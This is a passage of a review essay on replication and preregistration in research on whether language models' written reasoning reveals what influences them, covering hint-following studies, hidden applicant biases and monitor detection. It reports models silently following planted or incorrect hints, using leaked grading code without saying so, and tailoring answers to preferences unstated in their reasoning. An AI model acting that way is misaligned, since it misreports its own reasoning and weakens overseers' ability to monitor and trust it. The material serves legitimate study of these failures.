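6. The model decides on both versions of each application, starting with about 200 pairs and adding more in stages.
7. The search reports an attribute if the decisions differ by more than chance allows and the model cites it in at most 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

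The second step prevents the most serious forking paths. Because o3 is not shown the decisions, its hypotheses can't depend on the results. The applications used to generate the hypotheses were not strictly separate from the test data, since some tests used all 2,500 applications in the loan task. This should do little harm, because o3 was given only what applicants had written.

The fourth step removed 235 of 556 proposed attributes. For example, a test of résumé length failed because the longer versions also contained more accomplishments. A test of school prestige failed because the edits replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with an associate degree from a community college.

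The search analyzes the changed decisions with McNemar's test, which also allows for random variation. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions would change even between identical applications, but these changes should go equally often in both directions.

To account for testing many attributes, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If 80 attributes had no effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce four false positives on average. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 80 = 0.000625, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The researchers reported 52 biases across 21 combinations of model and task. They applied the correction separately to each combination, so they should expect at most about one false positive among the 52.

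The search may stop early for a strong result, but under a rule set beforehand. After a fraction t of the available applications, the p-value has to fall below

2 × (1 − Φ(z ÷ √t))

where z is the cutoff that corresponds to the final threshold and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80 attributes, z is about 3.42. Halfway through the data, a result therefore needs a p-value of about one in a million, and the requirement relaxes to 0.000625 only at the end. This removes nearly all the advantage that the simulated psychologists gained by checking after every participant. The search also abandons an attribute when its chance of ever reaching significance drops below 1%. Together the two rules saved about a third of the model calls.

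The published counts make it possible to follow every attribute from proposal to result:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Attributes proposed for the three tasks | 647 |
| After removal of duplicates | 556 |
| After removal of edits that changed something else | 321 |
| Combinations with seven models | 2,247 |
| Not routinely cited in ordinary decisions | 1,194 |
| Not routinely cited when the decision changed | 411 |
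| Statistically significant | 52 |

Some attributes that the search discarded had far larger effects than those it reported. Living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points in one test, but the model always cited it. Proficient English raised it by 21.5 points in another hiring test and appeared in 79% of the responses, though it went largely unmentioned in loan decisions. Because the 52 biases were selected by design, their small size is weak evidence of how strongly applicant attributes affect these models in general.

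### How well the search performs

In five repeated loan searches on Gemma 3 12B, Arcuschin and colleagues found the gender bias every time but a bias toward ethnic minorities only twice. A search with strict thresholds can be expected to miss small effects in some runs, so this inconsistency is not alarming. But all five runs used the same applications and model, so they test how much the procedure's results vary by chance, not whether the biases appear with other applications or models.

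The search also found 85% of the hidden biases that the researchers had planted in Gemma 3 27B, and identified their direction correctly every time. However, the researchers planted these biases by instructing the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, so finding them doesn't show that the search can detect a 3-point bias. The test also didn't include attributes known to have no effect, so it didn't directly measure the false positive rate.

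Only 67% of the biases' confidence intervals exclude zero, although every bias passed a stricter paired test. Arcuschin and colleagues present the 67% as reassurance that the biases are not noise, but it is better read as a mismatch between two methods, because the intervals ignore the pairing. The paired test suits the design and was part of their definition of a bias, which is good reason to trust it over the intervals. A researcher free to choose between the methods after seeing the results could have reported either 52 biases or 35.

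Another check makes the line between reported and unreported biases look less sharp. The researchers had the editing model rewrite the hiring applications three times for each of nine attributes and tested Gemma 3 12B on all the versions. Four of the attributes had counted as unverbalized biases in at least one model, and they shifted Gemma's decisions by an average of 1.6 points. The other five, which included willingness to relocate and basic software skills, shifted them by an average of 2.0 points. An attribute that misses the significance threshold may therefore still affect decisions.

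All 27 estimates in that check were positive, so Gemma slightly preferred whichever version emphasized the attribute. This might reflect the attributes themselves or how the editing model writes emphasized versions. A preference for emphasized versions can't explain the gender results in the main study, because models favored women whether the emphasized version was female or male.

The 30% threshold is more doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 pairs, a net difference of about 93 decisions. The reported p-value implies that about 355 decisions changed in either direction, so religion may have caused only a quarter of the changes and chance the rest. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. If all those citations were in cases where religion caused the change, the model acknowledged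 religion's influence nearly half the time. An attribute that caused 30% of the changes could pass the filter even if the model cited it every time it affected the decision.

This worry applies less to biases that models almost never cite, such as Claude's preference for ethnic minorities in loan decisions, which has a citation rate of 1.7%. The six individually published citation rates range from 1.0% to 12.4%, so all six biases would survive a threshold of 20%. Arcuschin and colleagues also published a test of stricter thresholds for hiring, but it seems to count every attribute that passed the first citation filter, whether or not the attribute ever reached significance. It lists 82 significant attributes for Gemma 3 12B, while the main results report one. For all six models in the test, the number listed equals the number that passed that filter.

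Even this study contains a forking path, in a follow-up that the researchers flag as tentative. QwQ-32B had favored applicants who spoke Spanish, and the researchers wanted to know whether language skills or ethnicity explained the preference. They tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs each. No language passed the corrected threshold. Spanish had uncorrected effects of 3.5 to 5 points, French and German were near zero, and Mandarin reached 5.5 points in one model and zero in another. The researchers considered this most consistent with an ethnic or cultural component. But they had described that explanation as predicting an effect for Spanish "and perhaps Mandarin," so either result for Mandarin would have fit it.

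### Selective publication

Flexible analysis distorts the results of a single study, and selective publication skews which studies readers see. The evidence for selective publication in psychology is strong. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist.

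Machine learning researchers have similar incentives. The same paper describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish results in which machine learning performs worse.

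Meta-analyses of research on people and AI show less consistent signs. Two common checks are Egger's test, which asks whether imprecise studies report larger effects, and trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the distribution:

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Egger's test | Missing studies estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) | Persuasion by language models | p = 0.018 | 0 |
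| *AutoAnalysis* (2026) | People and AI outperforming either alone | p = 0.098 | 0 |
| *AutoAnalysis* | AI improving people's performance | p < 0.001 | 0 |

The two checks disagree in two of the three rows. A significant Egger's test can also arise when small studies differ from large ones for reasons other than selective reporting. None of these reviews covers hint studies, where the same checks would work poorly because the number of questions often comes from a standard exam set and effects differ mainly because the hints differ.

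Selective publication could produce a literature of small false effects, but not follow rates of 30 points. Suppose many teams each test a cue that has no effect on 500 paired questions, and random variation changes 10% of the answers. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the significant results would show effects of a little over 3 points on average. If only those results were published, they would look much like a list of small application biases, which is why it matters that Arcuschin and colleagues corrected for every test they ran.

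Acknowledgment rates are more vulnerable to selective reporting, because they have no significance threshold to pass and researchers can change them by choosing which model to test. With Sonnet as the judge, Young found rates across twelve models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An honest paper about either of these models alone could still have badly misled readers about the other eleven.

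Some published results are evidence against heavy selection. Young reported that one hint, reordered options, hardly worked and that one hypothesis largely failed. Arcuschin and colleagues reported finding no significant demographic biases in Gemma-2-9B-it when they adapted an earlier study that had found some, and none in Russian when they adapted another. A researcher looking only for hidden influence would have been tempted to leave these results out.

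Competing incentives also shape research on AI reasoning. A striking example of hidden influence attracts attention, but a company that relies on reading its models' reasoning has reason to welcome evidence that the method works. In priming research, nearly every career and journal benefited from the same kind of positive result. Competing incentives don't guarantee a balanced literature, and they don't stop researchers from trying and discarding prompts before a study officially begins.

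## Do the findings hold across laboratories and models?

A result that came from flexible analysis or selective reporting should disappear when someone else collects new data. None of the 52 independent close replications of behavioral priming found a significant effect in the original direction.

Most hint experiments are based on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. As Young describes it, they added six kinds of hint to questions from the MMLU and GPQA exam sets. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Three teams have since repeated that experiment or a variant of it.

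### Three replications

| | Young | Redwood Research | Dhoot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models | 12 open-weight | 10 Claude, 10 GPT, 4 Gemini, 6 open-weight | 11 from six families |
| Questions per model | 300 MMLU, 198 GPQA | 250 to 2,994 MMLU, 198 GPQA | 60 GPQA |
| Hints | Six kinds, reworded, all incorrect | Six kinds in the original wording, correct and incorrect | Simple and complex, all incorrect |
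| Models that followed incorrect hints | 12 of 12 | 30 of 30 | 11 of 11 |

Redwood Research stayed closest to the original. Young made the hints more explicit, and Dhoot and colleagues repeated a variant by Emmons and colleagues, who had added hints that take some calculation to decode.

Redwood's project began after a conversation with Fabien Roger of Anthropic, a coauthor of the original study. This link deserves attention because every successful replication in priming research came from a team that included an original author. The two teams without such a link also found that every model they tested followed hints. A human designed Redwood's experiments, and an automated research system ran them. The post gives about an 85% chance that all its basic conclusions are accurate.

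In Young's 41,832 runs, average follow rates ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Acknowledgment rates varied even more, and the number of parameters a model uses at each step accounted for only 7% of that variation. Within two families, the newer model acknowledged hints more often, with the rate rising from 74.8% in DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9% in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and from 56.3% in QwQ-32B to 68.3% in Qwen3.5-27B. Both of Young's judging methods showed an increase in each family.

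However, newer models do not always acknowledge hints more often than older ones. Redwood found that GPT-5 acknowledged the hints it followed fairly often, while the GPT-5.6 models rarely did. Redwood could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, so part of the decline may come from the summaries rather than the reasoning itself.

All thirty of Redwood's models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, even under a looser standard that required only a mention of the hint. The median gap under that standard was about 21 percentage points. Young cites a similar asymmetry from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

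### The DeepSeek-R1 discrepancy

DeepSeek-R1 is the best test of whether the numbers replicate, because several teams have measured it:

| Study | Hints | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Five kinds, reworded | 74.8% |
| Young, judged by word patterns and a panel of models | The same responses | 94.8% |

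Redwood also found far more acknowledgment than Chen and colleagues had reported. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than in the original study, and Redwood could not explain why.

Young suggests that the acknowledgment rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. Young also writes that 74.8% "falls within the range reported by" the original study, but this is wrong because the figures Young cites from that study are 25% and 39%.

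Young changed the wording of the hints a good deal. The original hint about unauthorized access left the model to decide whether to use the answer, while Young's version included an instruction to use it. But Redwood kept the original wording and still found more acknowledgment. More explicit hints may have raised Young's figure, but they can't fully explain the increase.

Redwood also checked the provider, the company that runs the model on its servers. It confirmed the model and provider for every response, used R1 at its native numerical precision, and repeated some questions through a second provider. The two providers' results agreed within noise for every kind of hint. Chen and colleagues may have used a less reliable provider, as Redwood suggests, but nobody has shown that they did.

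The best-supported explanation for the difference in acknowledgment is the choice of judge model. Redwood gave the same R1 transcripts to two judges, and Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgment than the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The Claude 3 Opus figure was close to the original 39%. This match could be partly luck, because Chen and colleagues did not publish their exact judging instructions and Redwood had to write its own.

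One transcript shows why the judges disagree. The question concerns an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. Leaked grading code in the prompt accepts only asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 discusses the code several times but finally chooses to respect her refusal. Its final answer then recommends a guardian and never mentions the code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as acknowledgment because the reasoning discussed the code and the answer matched it. Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 had argued against relying on the code.

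Chen and colleagues also corrected their rates for chance switches, which raises them. Young did not, so applying the same correction to both studies would widen the gap. Young used only incorrect hints, which models acknowledge more often. Redwood's account suggests that the original study included correct hints too, and if the 39% averages over both kinds, this would explain some of the difference.

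The lower follow rate, one part of the discrepancy, remains unexplained. Explanations that involve the judge can't account for it, because researchers measure following by comparing answers and don't use the judge.

### When an explanation becomes a hidden moderator

Defenders of priming also attributed failed replications to differences between the studies, suggesting, for example, that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. The explanations for R1 deserve the same suspicion until someone varies one factor while holding the others fixed and finds that the result changes.

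Redwood tested the judge's effect on its own by changing nothing else. The choice between its two providers made no detectable difference. Wording and model version have not been tested on their own, but both are easy to test. Researchers could give R1 the old and new versions of each hint. They could also download an earlier copy of the model and run the same questions, whereas psychologists could not rerun the 1996 priming study with its original students.

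The suggestion that Chen and colleagues used an unreliable provider is closer to the priming defense. It excuses the original estimate, and outsiders can't test it without the original records. Until someone finds better evidence for it, the lower follow rate in the replication should count against the original estimate.

The disagreement over R1 also differs from the one in priming research, where a hidden moderator had to explain why an effect was missing altogether. In every study, R1 followed hints and sometimes failed to acknowledge them, so the dispute is about how often this happens.

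### Do recent Claude models still follow hints?

Anthropic has suggested in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that its newer models have largely stopped using hints. In the May 2025 card for Claude 4, it reported that Opus 4 used hints much less than earlier models, and "in some settings essentially not at all." In the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, published that autumn, it said the older tests no longer gave meaningful results because recent models rarely showed the behavior the tests depended on.

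Redwood's data contradict the broad version of this claim. Every Claude model it tested followed incorrect hints, although the newer models followed them less often than the older models in the original study. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate among the newer models, so the decline was not steady. Dhoot and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 chose the hinted answer more often with a simple hint than without one.

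The narrower claim about "some settings" may still be right. Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a wrong answer because the user suggested it, but it often followed leaked grading code. Someone who tested only user suggestions would conclude that the model ignores hints.

The test can still be useful when a model rarely follows hints. If a model follows hints on 5% of 3,000 questions, researchers have 150 influenced cases, enough to measure an acknowledgment rate of 50% to within about 8 percentage points. When the follow rate is low, they need more questions, or harder ones, as Redwood recommends. In its post, Redwood credited Roger with pointing out the mistake and expected Anthropic to correct the system cards.

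### Hints that take computation to use

Emmons and colleagues proposed a limit on silent influence. A language model can do only a fixed number of sequential steps of computation for each piece of text it writes. If using a cue takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can see. Otherwise, it can use the cue without writing anything about it, and its reasoning may simply justify an answer it has already reached.

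Dhoot and colleagues tested this idea with two kinds of hint. The simple hint gave an incorrect answer in a block of data. The complex hint gave a rule for working out an incorrect answer, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which is option C.

In all 11 models, the rate of following simple hints without acknowledging them was above the baseline, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With complex hints, the rate fell close to the baseline in most models. GPT-5.5 dropped from 38 points above the baseline to 5. Qwen3-32B was also still 5 points above, and Qwen3.5-122B was 17 points above, but its complex hints used a different rule, so its figure isn't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always showed the calculation, as the theory predicts.

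The result is harder to interpret for most of the other models. Nearly all of them could decode the complex hints when they were asked to and could reason in writing, so they mostly seem to have ignored these hints. Ignoring a hint doesn't show whether a model could have used it silently, and Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate inability from reluctance.

The judge's task also changed. For simple hints, the judge checked whether the reasoning referred to or relied on the supplied answer, but for complex hints it checked whether the reasoning carried out the calculation. A model could pass the second test without saying why it was doing the calculation or that the result decided its answer.

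Dhoot and colleagues measured how much models need written reasoning by comparing how accurately they decoded a hint with and without such reasoning. They used five kinds of rule at three levels of difficulty. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it improved Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. Most models could solve short logic puzzles without written reasoning, but OLMo-3's accuracy without it fell from 83% on the easiest puzzles to 4% on the hardest.

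Some of the harder rules were less demanding than they looked. The multiplication hints required only the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number. For a model that uses this shortcut, multiplying 42,098 by 4,657 is not much harder than multiplying two-digit numbers.

Whether a model needed written reasoning to decode a hint also didn't predict how openly it used the hint. Even when a model could decode a hint without written reasoning, it followed the hint silently in no more than 30% of cases. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that models often show their work when they don't have to because training has made it a habit, and they warn that training against a monitor could remove that habit.

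The computation argument gives no protection against the simplest cues, such as a professor's opinion, which take almost no computation to follow.

If Dhoot and colleagues' judge saw only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, some of the apparent concealment behind its 38 points may come from text that the summary left out. The two smallest simple-hint effects came from open-weight models, whose full reasoning outsiders can read. This fits that explanation, but with only 11 models the pattern could have other causes.

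### Preferences instead of planted answers

Exam questions with planted answers are an unusual way to influence a model. Gema and colleagues tested the influence of user preferences with 5,000 prompts, varying where the preference appeared and how directly the text stated it. For example, the model could read a summary of the user's politics in the message or have to infer them from emails returned by a software tool. The text for a given preference was the same whether it appeared in the message or in the tool's output.

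In all 15 models, stated decisions to follow the preference were less common when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo-3.1-32B. In every model, these decisions were also less common when the preference had to be inferred than when the text stated it explicitly.

These rates cover only answers that matched the preference. To find how often silent matches occurred among all eligible responses, Gema and colleagues calculated

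unverbalized adoption = follow rate × (1 − stated-decision rate)

Unverbalized adoption is the share of all answers that match the preference without a stated decision. If half of the answers match and 60% of those come with a stated decision, unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. It was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for preferences from tools than for those in the user's message, again in all 15 models. OLMo had a low rate of stated decisions for tool preferences, but its unverbalized adoption was also low because its answers seldom matched those preferences.

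Eleven of the models rated how clearly each text revealed the preference, since models may have mentioned inferred preferences less because those were harder to understand. Among texts with equal ratings, models still stated a decision 13 to 14 points more often for explicit preferences.

Models did not reliably improve when told to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap in unverbalized adoption between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that unverbalized adoption rose for preferences in the user's message.

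Seeing the reasoning also did little to help a language model detect tailored answers. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to score how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. When shown both the answer and the reasoning, it ranked a tailored response above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The reasoning added only 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable improvement when it came from tools.

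The findings are impressively consistent across models, but they all come from one team and one set of scenarios. Gema and colleagues cite related work by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, who presented a cue either as an instruction to act on it secretly or as a casual aside. A monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behavior caused by the instruction. With the aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four tasks. This supports the idea that the influence of indirect cues is harder to detect, though the two versions differed in more than directness.

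### Reversed questions

Models can also be influenced by something they don't mention when researchers plant no cue. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with pairs of questions such as whether Lota, Chile, is larger in area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo is larger than Lota. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. Each chain of thought can look reasonable on its own, and the model doesn't mention a general leaning toward yes in either.

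The researchers asked each question many times so that an occasional slip would not count. They classed a pair as unfaithful only if the model was significantly more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched its general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question.

The first published rates were alarming, but later ones were much lower:

| Model | March 2025 version | Later version |
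|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.6% | 1.84% without extended reasoning, 0.04% to 0.25% with it |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 0.37% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.6% | 0.49% |

Much of the decline came from removing ambiguous questions. If a city's area could mean the city or its metropolitan region, a model could answer yes to both questions by using a different meaning each time. Five rounds of manual checks and better filters reduced the range of rates across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%. The March figure for Claude is outside even the earlier range, so other changes to the study must have contributed too.

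The final set contained 4,834 pairs, and the researchers estimate that about 2% of them are still ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen model configurations had unfaithfulness rates below 2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an ambiguous pair counts as unfaithful only if the errors fit the model's leaning, but rates of a few tenths of a percent are hard to distinguish from leftover ambiguity.

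The higher rates are more convincing. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.5% of pairs, and still did so on 9.1% of a separate set of geographic questions designed to reduce ambiguity. For eight models with low rates, the researchers raised the number of responses per question from 20 to 100, and an average of 77% of the flagged pairs still qualified. Regression to the mean probably explains why some pairs dropped out.

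*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by experimentally comparing a model's explanations with its behavior. It reports cases in which the chain of thought left out important parts of a decision, so that a reader could not have predicted the model's action from it. These cases show that such omissions also occur without planted hints, but individual examples can't show how common they are.

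### Prompt techniques that did not replicate

Some claims about how prompts affect language models have failed when other researchers retested them. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) reports retests of five such claims in June 2024 on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers hand-picked 150 tasks from each of five sets of reasoning problems because many published tasks were faulty. In one popular set, 10.9% of the questions had punctuation errors.

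| Addition to the prompt | Original claim, as Vaugrante and colleagues report it | Average change in accuracy on retesting |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 35.9% average improvement | 0% |
| An instruction to act as an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | 1% higher |
| An emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | 115% relative improvement | 1% higher |
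| A biography of a highly or poorly educated user | Worse answers for the poorly educated user | 1% lower for both |
| The question repeated | 2.5% to 2.9% higher accuracy | Significant gains only for the two Llama 3 models |

The original paper on emotional appeals reported its results selectively, focusing on whichever appeal worked best. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the average from that paper's numbers and got a relative improvement of 2.6%.

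These failures are less decisive than the priming ones. The retests used new tasks and mostly newer models, so they were not close replications. Many of the newer models already reasoned step by step without being asked, so instructing them to do so would add little. Vaugrante and colleagues reply that the effect was also missing in GPT-3.5, which often did not reason step by step unless asked.

Small effects could also have gone undetected in their analysis. The same tasks appeared with and without each addition, but the reported chi-square values look like they came from a test for two separate groups, which is less sensitive. An 8.7-point gain for Llama 3 70B on one set of 150 tasks was not significant. But the combined results cover 4,500 answers per condition, enough to rule out an average improvement anywhere near 36%.

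Unlike hints, the failed techniques, such as emotional appeals and user biographies, don't point to an answer. Their effects were also measured differently. Tests of these techniques measured the net change in accuracy, so a prompt that corrected 50 answers and made 50 others wrong would appear to have no effect. The later hint studies count switches toward one named option, so such changes can't cancel out.

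The retests covered models from 2024, so they can't establish how current models respond to the same phrases. But they show that a cue's effect on language models can look large in the first paper and mostly disappear in the next. So far, this has not happened with hints.

### Direction, size and generality

The direction of the basic finding has replicated. Incorrect hints drew answers toward the hinted option in all 53 model tests across the three replications, and the models did not always acknowledge following the hints. The 53 tests are not independent, because several models appear in more than one study and only three teams ran the tests. Even so, priming research never had three outside teams that all found the effect.

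The effect sizes have not replicated. Restated as omission rates, the R1 figures fell from 61% in the original study to 25% or 5% in Young's, depending on the judge. The rates for reversed questions fell even further. In both cases the first published number was the most alarming, as it usually was in priming research. The causes seem to differ, since stricter judging and ambiguous questions inflated these early figures, while small samples and selective publication inflated the priming effects. The first estimate of hidden influence in a new study is still likely to be too high.

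Models of different sizes and from different developers follow several kinds of hint, but most of the evidence comes from two multiple-choice exam sets. How often a model acknowledges such influence in one test is a poor guide to how often it will in another. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, gpt-oss-120b had the second-highest acknowledgment rate of Young's 12 models, at 84.9%. In Gema and colleagues' study, the same model often followed the user's preferences but seldom stated a decision to do so. Even within one study, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the grader hints it followed but only 24.2% of the professor hints. A single acknowledgment rate is therefore not enough to establish that a model's reasoning is safe to rely on for other cues.

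## Preregistration and the design of a convincing test

Readers of a hint study often can't tell whether the researchers chose the judge, the threshold or the model after seeing the results. Preregistration lets readers check, because the researchers file a dated plan before collecting any data, usually on a public site such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted. Anyone can later compare the paper with the plan and see whether the researchers changed a hypothesis, dropped an outcome or collected data for longer than planned.

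A Registered Report goes further than preregistration because the journal reviews the introduction and methods before the study begins. If the journal accepts them, it commits to publishing the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This keeps the journal from favoring positive results and removes much of the researchers' freedom to search for them.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of Registered Reports and 96% of standard psychology reports, counting only the first hypothesis in each article. They think less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain the gap, though some of it may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

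Preregistration without a journal's commitment to publish has a less impressive record. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar non-preregistered studies found almost the same average share of positive results, 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

### What a plan can't fix

Preregistration does not correct a flawed measure. Suppose a team registered the usual hint procedure, with one unhinted run, one hinted run and one judge. Even if the team followed this plan exactly, it would count answers that changed by chance as influenced by the hint, and acknowledgments that the judge missed as omissions by the model. If the hinted prompts were also longer, preregistration would not separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the extra text.

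A vague plan also leaves most of the choices open. Young predicted that models would acknowledge subtle hints less often than overt ones, and the result depended on the judge. To settle the matter, a registered plan would have had to specify the judge, its instructions and how to combine the different hints, as well as the prediction.

Researchers can't anticipate everything when they preregister a study. Mac Giolla and colleagues preregistered their review of priming replications but did not expect so many effects to point the opposite way from the originals. A p-value doesn't show an effect's direction, so they had to change how they coded those results. They also added an unplanned meta-analysis, which produced the average effect of 0.002 for independent teams. They disclosed both changes, so readers can decide how much weight to give the average.

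### A retraction over preregistration

The best-known warning about preregistration claims comes from *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), which *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted in September 2024. The paper reported on 16 new findings from four coordinated laboratories that had used large samples, preregistration and open methods. It said that the high replication rate justified confidence in these practices.

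In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the blogger Jessica (2024), who had reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, quotes the retraction notice. According to the notice, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, although the article stated that they had. The notice also cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data." The investigation followed a critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, in which Bak-Coleman and Devezer pointed out that replicability had not been the project's original outcome. The project had set out to study whether investigating a phenomenon scientifically could itself make the effect decline.

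One author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, so expertise did not prevent the problem. Jessica also searched for the preregistrations that the paper reported for its pilot studies and found only a handful. In a comment on the post, Gelman wrote that tools like preregistration can improve good science but can't turn bad science into good science. A reader who sees the word "preregistered" in a hint study still has to open the plan and check that it predates the data and covers the headline result.

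### How common plans are in research on model reasoning

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies of model reasoning are preregistered. Preregistration was unusual in the wider field of natural language processing in 2021, when van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer described it as "rarely discussed" in *Preregistering NLP research*. They argued for both preregistration and Registered Reports. Young, whose hint study is among the largest, states that it was not preregistered.

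Several 2026 studies on related questions did fix their plans in advance and reported unfavorable results. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) registered four hypotheses on OSF and disclosed that its researchers had already seen some accuracy results for one model. It later reported that a check of its language-model judge fell short of the registered minimum kappa of 0.7.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether models represent a choice before making it, set a stricter test, requiring a probe to beat four baselines for its main hypothesis to hold. The probe beat one by 2 percentage points, roughly tied with two and lost to the fourth by 17 points. The researchers declared the hypothesis unsupported and did not run the tests that depended on it. Without the preregistered plan, they could have reported only the comparison that worked.

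*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which studied how reasoning models interpret words such as "some" and "or," set out its predictions and which results would refute them before the main runs. Several predictions failed, as did all four remedies it had planned to test. The researchers also report replacing the planned statistical model because their software couldn't fit it. They kept the plan in a dated project log rather than a public registry, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

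### Do cheap reruns make preregistration unnecessary?

Some researchers see less need for preregistration when the subjects are language models, and Michelle Vaccaro describes their case in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many designs, but they see little benefit in it when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others argue that machine learning researchers already share their code, so anyone who doubts a result can cheaply rerun the experiment. Hint studies can also share every transcript, whereas priming researchers could not share a participant's walk down a corridor in the same way.

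Vaccaro replies that low cost makes the problem worse, because researchers can try many designs in private and publish the one that worked. Sharing the final code lets others reproduce the result but doesn't reveal the earlier designs. To demonstrate this danger, Vaccaro measured anchoring in language models under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question, anchor and rule for outliers. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present them as evidence that it generalizes.

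Preregistration would add little to a finding as large and as widely repeated as the effect of incorrect hints, but much more to a bias of 3 points or a difference between two kinds of hint. Reruns help with these smaller claims only if someone changes the wording, the questions or the judge, because an exact repeat also repeats any lucky choice in the original design. The computing for *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cost less than $5, so a skeptic could easily repeat the study, but a researcher could just as easily try twenty versions of a similar one.

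A researcher can get around preregistration by privately trying designs until one works, then registering it as if it were new. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A researcher can still lie, but a false statement on a public record is riskier than saying nothing.

### Untouched questions, frozen code and future models

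Researchers can also set aside test questions and leave them untouched until the design is final. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) fixed its plan on October 26, 2026, and recorded a digital fingerprint of every script before opening the test data. The analysis stops if a script no longer matches its fingerprint. A hint study could freeze the judge's version and instructions in the same way.

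A fingerprint proves that a file hasn't changed since the freeze, but someone may have tried other versions earlier. The dates in a team's own code repository are weaker evidence than those in a public registry, because the team can rewrite them. Untouched questions protect against hints or questions that worked by luck, but not against a judge that makes the same mistake on every question.

Researchers will always think of some analyses after preregistering, so *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis. "Preregistered" means that the thresholds were frozen before the run. "Rule before running" means that the researchers thought of the analysis later but wrote down how to read the result before seeing it. The other labels are "exploratory" and "pilot." One preregistered test found a gain of 6.4 percentage points, below the 8.25 its plan required, and the paper lists that result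 as unclear.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a more unusual safeguard, in which researchers develop a study on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the final test on the first qualifying model released. They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and in the other, which of two arbitrary days in a food diary was lower in calories.

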